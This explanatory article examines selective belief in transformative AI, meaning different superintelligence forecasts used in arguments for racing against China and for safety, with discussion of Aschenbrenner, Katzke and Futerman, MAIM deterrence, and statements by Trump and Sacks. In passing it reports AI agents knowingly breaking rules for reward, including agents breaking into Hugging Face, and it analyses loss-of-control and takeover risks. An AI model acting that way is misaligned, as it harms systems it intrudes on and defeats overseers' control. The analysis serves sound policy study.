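# Selective belief in transformative AI in arguments about competition and safety

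## What selective belief is and how to recognise it

Selective belief in transformative AI means giving the same AI development a high probability in one argument and a low one in another, without stating a reason for the difference. It matters because the two arguments that dominate policy on advanced AI both depend on a forecast of how soon very capable systems will arrive. The competition argument is that a country or company must move fast because a rival could get powerful AI first. The safety argument is that development needs limits because powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.

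A hypothetical adviser to a national government tells a committee on Monday that superintelligence is three years away, that whoever builds it first will set the terms for everyone else, and that the country must not lose a month. On Tuesday, when a reporter asks about a bill that would require safety tests for the most powerful models, the adviser says legislators should not regulate science fiction. A three-year timeline would mean the bill's sponsors are worried about something close at hand, while dismissing superintelligence as science fiction would remove the reason to hurry to build it before China does.

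A safety campaigner can make the same mistake in reverse. On Monday the campaigner warns that superintelligence could escape human control within three years. On Tuesday, when asked what happens if a rival state builds it first, the campaigner calls superintelligence a sales pitch. In both cases, the contradiction doesn't show which forecast was right, and the bill might be a bad one even if superintelligence is close.

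The complaint goes back at least to 2023, when the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* described people who "want to have it both ways". They saw no need to worry about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) because they thought AI was just another technology, yet they also refused to spend time on it because the delay might lose them the race.

### The terms

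Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, as AI that matches humans at most mental work, but writers set very different standards for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, give what they call the most common formulation, in which AI matches or outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to do most tasks as well as the most competent humans do them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) extends that to every cognitive domain and adds the ability to pursue complex goals unaided over long periods. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024)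 sets the highest standard, saying AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI could meet the lowest of these standards and fall well short of the highest, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only be using different definitions.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for anything from AI that beats the brightest humans in all domains to AI that beats humanity's combined intelligence. What the Commission calls AGI would count as superintelligence by the lower standard.

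Since September 2026, an American official's use of the term "superintelligence" has also been weaker evidence of what that official believes. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An official who has used the term since the order was signed may mean an ordinary chatbot.

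A timeline is a set of probabilities for when a stated level of AI will arrive, such as 10 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2035 and 80 per cent by 2060. People often quote only the middle figure. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent. Readers can't tell from that figure how much probability falls on the next five years, which both arguments depend on.

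Takeoff is the speed at which AI moves from about human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would probably need a feedback loop, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues also describe a slow takeoff, in which states and societies would have time to adapt.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower every rival, including nuclear powers. Whether a small lead could grow into one depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. The Astral Codex Ten essay points out that nobody "won" electricity or the car in a way that changed the balance of power, because latecomers could copy the technology and catch up. A country six months behind would have slightly worse AI in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could have roughly human-level systems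 while the leader's were vastly superhuman. Even that lead might not be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Rendall and colleagues list it as the third danger of an AI race, after the familiar dangers of falling behind a rival and starting a war.

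### Four positions

In each of the two arguments, a speaker can accept or deny that superintelligence will come soon. "Soon" means within whatever period the speaker uses to create urgency.

| | Accepts it in the safety argument | Denies it in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts it in the competition argument** | Consistent believer | Race-only believer |
| **Denies it in the competition argument** | Danger-only believer | Consistent sceptic |

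The adviser is a race-only believer and the campaigner a danger-only believer. Those are the two selective positions.

The table covers only whether superintelligence arrives, so a large group of people fall outside its selective cells. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the "dominance" doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, some of them as early as 2026 to 2029. Adherents of the "extinction" doctrine largely agree about the pace but expect humans to lose control. The two groups disagree about whether the builders can control the system. Someone who says that superintelligence is close and that engineers will be able to control it may be badly wrong, but has used one forecast throughout and is therefore a consistent believer.

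Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, belongs to the same category. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he claims that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, and he also worries openly about self-destruction on the way there.

People who hold the third doctrine, "replacement", are the consistent sceptics. They expect AI to take over many human tasks, but doubt that it will let one power defeat all others or cause human extinction. They can still want subsidies for chip factories and laws against AI fraud, since neither depends on superintelligence.

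Real opinions don't always fit the table's categories. Amadori and colleagues say that the boundaries between their doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge across them. A speaker who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 15 per cent neither accepts nor denies that it will arrive by then. Their belief is selective if that estimate changes depending on whether they are discussing competition or safety.

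### The test

A speaker shows selective belief when they make two statements about the same level of AI and the same period that imply incompatible probabilities, and give no reason for the difference.

Selective belief requires the speaker to assert the forecast, so granting an opponent's premise for the sake of argument does not count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, provisionally accept the main assumptions of people who want to race to AGI, then argue that racing would still be a mistake. Quoting those assumptions as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own beliefs would falsely suggest that the two contradict themselves.

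Level and period matter because some forecasts that look different fit together perfectly well. Any superintelligence also counts as AGI, and anything that exists by 2029 has arrived by 2035. For one speaker at one time, then,

P(superintelligence by 2029) ≤ P(AGI by 2029) ≤ P(AGI by 2035).

A speaker can consistently give superintelligence by 2029 a 20 per cent chance and AGI by 2035 a 70 per cent chance, or call AGI imminent and superintelligence distant. But two estimates can conflict even when they concern different levels of AI and different dates. Suppose an adviser says on Monday that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2029, and on Tuesday that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. These estimates conflict because superintelligence by 2029 would mean that AGI had also arrived by 2035, so AGI by 2035 must be at least as likely.

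The test is easiest to abuse when speakers don't give a probability, and most never do. "China could have superintelligence in three years" and "superintelligence is speculative" are both compatible with a probability of 5 per cent. A speaker who says both may hold one low estimate and think that even a small chance of losing the race justifies haste. If that speaker then refuses to guard against an equally small chance of catastrophe, they may be weighing the risks unevenly, but their belief has not changed. Where a statement can be read in a way that makes the speaker consistent, it is fair to read it that way. The invented adviser's statement can't be, because the adviser said flatly that superintelligence is three years away.

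The last condition is the hardest to verify. There are coherent reasons for treating the two arguments differently, and a speaker who states one has answered the charge of selectivity, even if the reason is poor. A missing reason is weak evidence of selectivity in a thirty-second television clip, but much stronger evidence in an hour of testimony or a long essay, where the speaker had room to give one.

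### Three false positives

The most common mistake is to treat a coalition as if it had a single set of beliefs. "Washington" may seem both to believe in an AGI race and to scoff at AI doom, but different people may hold the two views. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials are divided on whether AGI is near. If one official is alarmed about China and another scorns safety rules, that shows a disagreement within the administration. The parties in Congress also differ. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both talk of a race with China, but Republicans do so to warn against overregulation and Democrats to argue that well-designed guardrails can help innovation. An organisation can count as a single speaker when it issues a formal text in its own name. All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security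 Review Commission voted for its 2024 report, so the report's forecast can fairly be attributed to the Commission.

People who contradict their earlier statements may have changed their minds. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of when AGI will arrive have fallen swiftly in recent years, so someone who called superintelligence science fiction in 2022 and an urgent matter in 2026 may simply have followed the evidence. Contradictory statements made a week apart are therefore much better evidence of selective belief than statements made four years apart. The speaker's later statements also help, because a real change of mind should show up in arguments about both competition and safety. If the speaker uses the new, shorter timeline whenever the subject is China and the old one whenever it is regulation, a change of mind does not explain the contradiction.

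The third false positive arises because many speakers use "the AI race" to mean competition for market share. Transformer quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that winning the race means that the world runs on American technology and not on China's. A person can urgently press for that while thinking superintelligence is remote, and would then be a consistent sceptic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call this a race because it has no finishing line, just as there is no "GDP race". But selling more chips than a competitor does not decide whether a free country survives. When a speaker describes the stakes as permanent domination by the winner, market share no longer explains the urgency, and the speaker is committed to a forecast about much more powerful AI.

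### How the race with China became a race to AGI

Americans talked about an AI race with China before they saw AGI as the prize. Transformer dates the fear of losing that race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese firms. At that stage, AGI came up mainly in private. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

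In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer, worry about AGI was part of the motive, and it grew among senior officials after ChatGPT appeared. Three ideas then spread through policy circles: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer is not a neutral source on this history, because its main funder, as it discloses, also financed some of the policy groups involved. In public, meanwhile, superintelligence was discussed as a danger, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted mentions of it in congressional hearings, at a UN Security Council meeting and in the British prime minister's remarks about the threat it posed.

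On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on relations with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of its ten key recommendations. It asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a defence-priority rating for the supplies they would need. Neither measure concerned safety, but that does not make the Commission a race-only believer, because omitting a danger is different from denying it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute the recommendation's premise, arguing that China is not racing towards AGI and is mainly trying to spread existing AI through its economy.

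After January 2025, the Trump administration continued to treat AI as a race but became more doubtful about AGI. Its 2025 action plan sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology. The administration later returned to the language of transformative AI. A few days after the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the country ahead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

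The Commission itself has moved on to other subjects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production, from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), lists the main AI proposals, and a programme to build AGI is not among them. The listed proposals are security assessments for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and a requirement that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that the sales will not crowd out American needs.

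## What the case for racing and the case for caution both assume

A month after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build AGI are also reasons not to. Their argument is an internal critique: they grant what a supporter of racing has to believe and work out what else that supporter is committed to. They don't try to establish when superintelligence will arrive or whether people could control it. The critique is a useful check on selective belief because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in the reasoning or give up one of the premises.

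### The two premises

One premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this holds only under two conditions. The state's military capability would have to leap ahead, because rivals could match gradual improvement or intervene once they saw where it was leading. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, since a state that can still destroy American cities can deter an attack. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because a latecomer could match the gains from spreading AGI through an economy.

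In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner defends the premise with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power rests on conjecture about tiny drones, better sensors and mass-produced missile interceptors.

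The other premise is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. The case for racing also depends on this premise, because a Chinese government that saw nothing special in superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would be militarily decisive. The advantage may depend on the size of the gap, rather than on reaching a threshold beyond which AI overpowers anything weaker, as racers seem to imagine. AI at level 30 could then overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also think a large gap would be hard to keep, because AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. They rate the companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale. These doubts have to apply to both sides of the argument, because a rival also has less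 reason to bomb data centres to prevent a lead that would not be decisive.

### A rival's motive to attack first

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. China and Russia rely on their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an American superintelligence might take that ability away. If the premises are right, both governments know this and see the project as a threat to their survival. They also know that once the United States has superintelligence it will be too late to act, because they could not deter it. A limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip factories might then look less dangerous to them than submission. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to military force, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

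They consider three ways a country could race without provoking an attack:

- Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the country would have nobody to beat.
- It might keep the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give it away.
- Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win. That would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

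The answer about unaware rivals overlooks that a government unaware of the stakes today can understand them in three years. Aschenbrenner expects this of China, which gives the United States a reason to start early. But he also expects the same advances in AI to alert both governments, so China would probably understand the stakes well before anyone had superintelligence.

Some critics think a state could hide a data centre inside a factory that already draws heavy power. If they are right, a secret project might escape attack, and a treaty against such projects would be much harder to verify. That would weaken the case for caution, because Katzke and Futerman's hopes for a treaty also depend on large projects being easy to see.

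Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would happen. They expect policymakers who have never seen superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the risk of rogue AI. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think this restraint could fail if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A state is therefore more likely to attack a rival's project the more it believes in superintelligence, so a speaker who says China is racing for world domination can't also count on China to ignore an American project.

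### Losing control of the winning system

A country that avoided war would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control would be severe almost by definition, because a system able to defeat any superpower could also defeat the one that built it. They argue that the military premise also makes a loss of control more likely. To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to beat every other advanced AI of its time, which suggests a very fast takeoff. Methods that controlled weaker systems might then fail, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

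Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they end by saying that the racers' premise implies a high probability of it. They have shown only that loss of control is more likely in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. A risk can rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 and still be small. An engineer can also believe both that superintelligence could defeat any army and that it would obey orders.

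The evidence on likelihood has to come from elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that 40 per cent of AI researchers in the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to systems that already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Neither finding establishes how likely people are to lose control for good. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

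Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a better case that racing itself adds to the risk. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable AI stays below the level that its developer knows how to handle. A developer can learn from tests that its next system will exceed that level, but this doesn't help if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

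Supporters of racing can answer that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that those systems may eventually do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this reply themselves and concede part of it. But technical progress would not remove every danger they list. Someone could misuse a perfectly obedient AI, a state losing the race could start a war, and people could gradually hand power to machines because their competitors were doing so. Preventing these things takes laws, agreements and institutions, and faster progress in AI does not speed up their development.

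### Power at home

Katzke and Futerman's last danger would remain even if the United States won the race, avoided a war and kept control of its AI. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people. A race makes this danger worse because it rewards speed and secrecy, which allow little public oversight.

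The point is awkward for racers who say they are defending democracy. Aschenbrenner fears that nobody could ever remove a dictator who commands an obedient robot army, and that fear applies to an American dictator as much as to a Chinese one. The point matters less to a government that cares only about national survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume governments do, because a state can survive a coup.

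### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A supporter of racing can accept all these dangers and still call the race unavoidable. It would be unavoidable in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers make it a trust dilemma instead, where each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and races only if it expects the rival to race.

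In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed pairs match their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that a treaty could work even if inspectors could not catch every violation.

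The numbers in the table are only illustrative, though, and an example elsewhere in the same paper leads to a very different answer. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and stopping a 20 per cent risk, so a state concerned only with survival builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. This is also a trust dilemma, but it requires far more trust. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, and including them would lower the level of trust required. How much trust a country needs therefore depends on how large the dangers are, which the two premises don't specify.

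Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but they show each step from the racers' view to their own. The table gives one country's payoffs, and they intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
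| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Even when the dangers are counted, racing is still the better choice for a country whatever its rival does. Doubting that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage removes the reward for it, but a country still never does worse by racing. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint, as a trust dilemma requires, only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation, such as more time for safety work and a lower risk of war. A critic could accept everything they say about the dangers but deny that cooperation would deliver those benefits, and so see no trust dilemma.

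Other critics say that Katzke and Futerman mix the interests of citizens and states in their payoffs. Mutual restraint may be best for the American and Chinese publics, while a government might prefer to win alone. The officials who would control a superintelligence might welcome the concentration of power that citizens should fear. This objection weakens the argument about democracy more than the arguments about nuclear war and AI takeover, because officials would suffer from those too.

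An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a bleaker account of the same game. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each fears the other's victory more. The article argues that each can ignore the risk of extinction because the whole world shares it. That is a mistake, since a country that causes human extinction dies with everyone else, although one country's restraint won't remove the risk if the other carries on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials could similarly come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

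### The racer's best reply

Aschenbrenner, who accepts both the military stakes and the danger, concludes that the United States needs a long lead. With a two-month lead, it would have no margin for safety and would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or moving a large share of its computing power to safety research.

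Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unrealistic because a country could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, and a secret programme to build more would not have upset the balance. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret AI programme could upset it. Katzke and Futerman share Aschenbrenner's belief in superintelligence, but they think governments that held this belief would see that racing was against their interests, whereas he thinks such governments would be unable to resist racing.

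His reply is consistent, and it is strong if the rival will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case, because they don't think any rival is certain to race. In 2025 they noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved freely between leading laboratories and countries. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. The two papers share two authors, so their conclusions are not independent. Both papers warn that if the United States races, it could persuade China to race too.

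The plan also risks war. The longer and more obvious the American lead, the stronger China's motive to attack before it is too late. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could get that far without a preventive war. Even if it did, China would have to trust a promise that an all-powerful United States could break at will.

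A long lead makes a country safer only if its government is willing to give up some of that lead by slowing down. Rendall and colleagues say that Aschenbrenner took this willingness for granted, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Someone who uses Aschenbrenner's argument for speed but opposes every proposal to slow down has dropped the part of it that answered the safety objection.

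### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. If a state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They think a crude version of MAIM already exists and that states could make it more stable by agreeing on escalation steps and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that fully automated AI research would clearly justify sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that strong defences could leave rivals with no option except missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually make huge, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. The blogger Zvi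 Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that MAIM works only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously and believes its rivals would act to stop it, but governments may prefer to ignore the issue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when much less is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the danger as American ones.

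### Coherent reasons to weigh the arguments differently

A speaker who uses the same forecast for both arguments could still have at least five good reasons to find one much stronger than the other. Each reason commits the speaker to saying something openly.

The case for racing and the case for caution may concern different levels of AI. Systems well short of AGI could strengthen an army or an economy, while an AI takeover might require superintelligence. Someone who relies on this difference would have to say that the race is for an ordinary advantage, not lasting domination. This reasoning fails for anyone who thinks superintelligence will decide the race. Superintelligence can't be more probable than AGI by any given date, so a person with that view must take the dangers of AGI at least as seriously as the prospect of superintelligence.

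Infrastructure and rules may also take different amounts of time to put in place. Aschenbrenner complains that American power projects can spend a decade in reviews and permitting, so a government might reasonably start building now and write rules when it knows more. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation and public deliberation are slow too, especially in democracies. The speaker would have to estimate how long each task takes and compare both estimates with the same arrival date for powerful AI. If powerful AI is three years away and a safety regulator would take three years to set up, work on the regulator also has to start now.

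Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad safety law. Advocates of racing can reply that the delay caused by such a law could also do permanent harm, because it might let a dictatorship build superintelligence first and that dictatorship might never fall. Both sides need to say which losses they consider permanent and how fast a takeoff they expect. Advocates of racing can't assume a fast takeoff when they argue that a lost lead is permanent and a slow one when they argue that engineers will have time to correct their mistakes.

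Someone who is confident that people can control superintelligence has a good reason to worry more about China than about rogue AI, provided they say how likely control is to fail, what evidence supports that estimate, and whether it still holds at the speed of a race. Safety campaigners who believe that people cannot control superintelligence have a coherent reason to dismiss the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody gains a decisive advantage from a system that nobody controls. These campaigners can therefore say that neither country would win, but they have to admit that a Chinese superintelligence would be just as dangerous as an American one.

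Finally, people disagree about what the rival will do. A campaigner for caution may think that superintelligence is close and that China isn't trying to build it first. The second belief is a claim about China's plans, so the campaigner would have to say what evidence would disprove it and what the United States should do if China changed course. Someone who favors racing because they expect China to compete at full speed should say whether American restraint could change that, and should be able to reconcile the expectation with other policies, such as selling China advanced chips.

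## Statements that invoke superintelligence for the race and dismiss it as a danger

Race-only believers are harder to find in public life than the hypothetical adviser might suggest. President Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen and the company OpenAI have all urged the United States to beat China in AI, and each has at some point played down the dangers of advanced AI or left them out. But none of the four clearly fails the test for selective belief. They mostly reject the claim that powerful AI will do terrible harm, and a person can reject that claim while being certain that powerful AI is coming. Trump comes closest to failing, because he makes the most sweeping claims in both arguments.

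### Donald Trump, September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. The next day, reporters asked Trump about regulation and a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He continued, "But whoever wins with AI wins." He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

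Nine days later, Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly, just after the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him complaining that people who once predicted mass death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He also conceded that every major technology "brings challenges" and that "we have to be careful".

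In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence". The name is the weakest evidence that he believes in superintelligence when discussing the race but not when discussing its dangers, which he mocks people for fearing. It also covers AI that already exists, so using it doesn't predict anything about future AI. Days before the speech, Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, and he complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc grouped the order that followed on 29 September with Trump's renamings of a gulf and a lake.

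The comparison with the industrial revolution does carry one. AI on that scale is transformative AI, and "will be" implies a high probability that it is coming. "Won't happen" implies a very low probability of catastrophe. The two fit together only if catastrophe would remain very unlikely once transformative AI existed. For a catastrophe that only transformative AI could cause,

P(catastrophe) = P(transformative AI) × P(catastrophe, given transformative AI).

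If "will" means 90 per cent and "won't" means at most 1 per cent, the probability of catastrophe if the technology arrives can be no higher than about 1.1 per cent. Trump hasn't contradicted himself, but he is committed to near certainty that the most powerful technology in history will not go catastrophically wrong. Hadshar's 2023 review found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction, which counts against his position.

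Trump's remarks about winning may also concern something more ordinary than world domination. Britain grew rich and powerful by leading the industrial revolution, and its steam engines stayed under their owners' control. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that in November Trump was praising the "riches" that AI brings. He also treats some dangers as real. In June 2026, the Federal Register (2026) published an order in which he linked "global AI dominance" to cybersecurity and gave a federal committee 30 days to make the cyber defence of national security systems a priority. On the day he signed the order on "super intelligence", he had nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to lunch to discuss the risks of AI, according to *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

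He comes closest to contradicting himself in the Irish remarks. Superville and Tang say he argued winning the race would help address the risks, yet he also said the things critics bring up won't happen. If they won't happen, there is no need to win a race to address them. He may think some risks are real, such as Chinese hackers with better AI than America's, and others imaginary, such as the attacking robots he mentioned at the UN. That would make him consistent, but in Ireland he didn't say which risks he meant.

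Trump dismisses catastrophe because, he says, the people predicting it were wrong about the climate. This is a poor reason. As Kovac points out, Trump's claim that climate change is a hoax is false. The people now warning about AI also include Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who are building it. They have made some of the boldest predictions about what AI will achieve as well as some of the gravest warnings. If doubts about the forecasters are enough to dismiss the warnings, they should also weaken the prediction that AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution.

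*Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fox News report that Trump also claimed at the UN that the United States has a large lead over China. That claim weakens his case for haste, since a country with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, showed on the same September weekend that a politician can worry about both AI's dangers and competition with China. Superville and Tang quote him as wanting "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", without losing America's edge over China.

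On the charitable reading, Trump believes that transformative AI is coming and is very sure that it won't end in catastrophe. The test can't be applied more strictly because he gave no dates and never said how capable an AI he had in mind.

### David Sacks, August 2025 to September 2026

Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. His fullest statement on superintelligence is a post on X from 9 August 2025, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in a post titled *David Sacks is correct*. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. In those narratives, AI would take off rapidly, with the leading model improving itself, leaving the others far behind and soon becoming a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar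 test scores, companies kept overtaking one another with each release, and models were developing different strengths. He called AGI overhyped and wrote twice that competition among American companies "helps America win the AI race".

Those observations are evidence against a single company pulling far ahead of the others. They are much weaker evidence about how fast the whole field is moving, because five companies could all reach superintelligence within a few months of one another. No one would expect a takeoff driven by automated research before AI could do most of the research. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, but within a year OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in pursuit of a reward. He did admit that the situation "could change".

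Whether he was consistent depends on what he meant by a race. He can consistently call AGI overhyped and worry about market share, but not about who gets superintelligence first. He has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which fits a race for market share, but he may not have kept to that definition. One way to check is to replace "race" with "market" in his later statements and see whether they still make sense.

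At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that with 1,200 different state laws on AI, "I worry that we could lose the AI race", as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. He called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. Public enthusiasm matters a great deal to a country that wants its people and businesses to adopt AI, but it would matter much less in a contest between a few laboratories to build a superintelligence.

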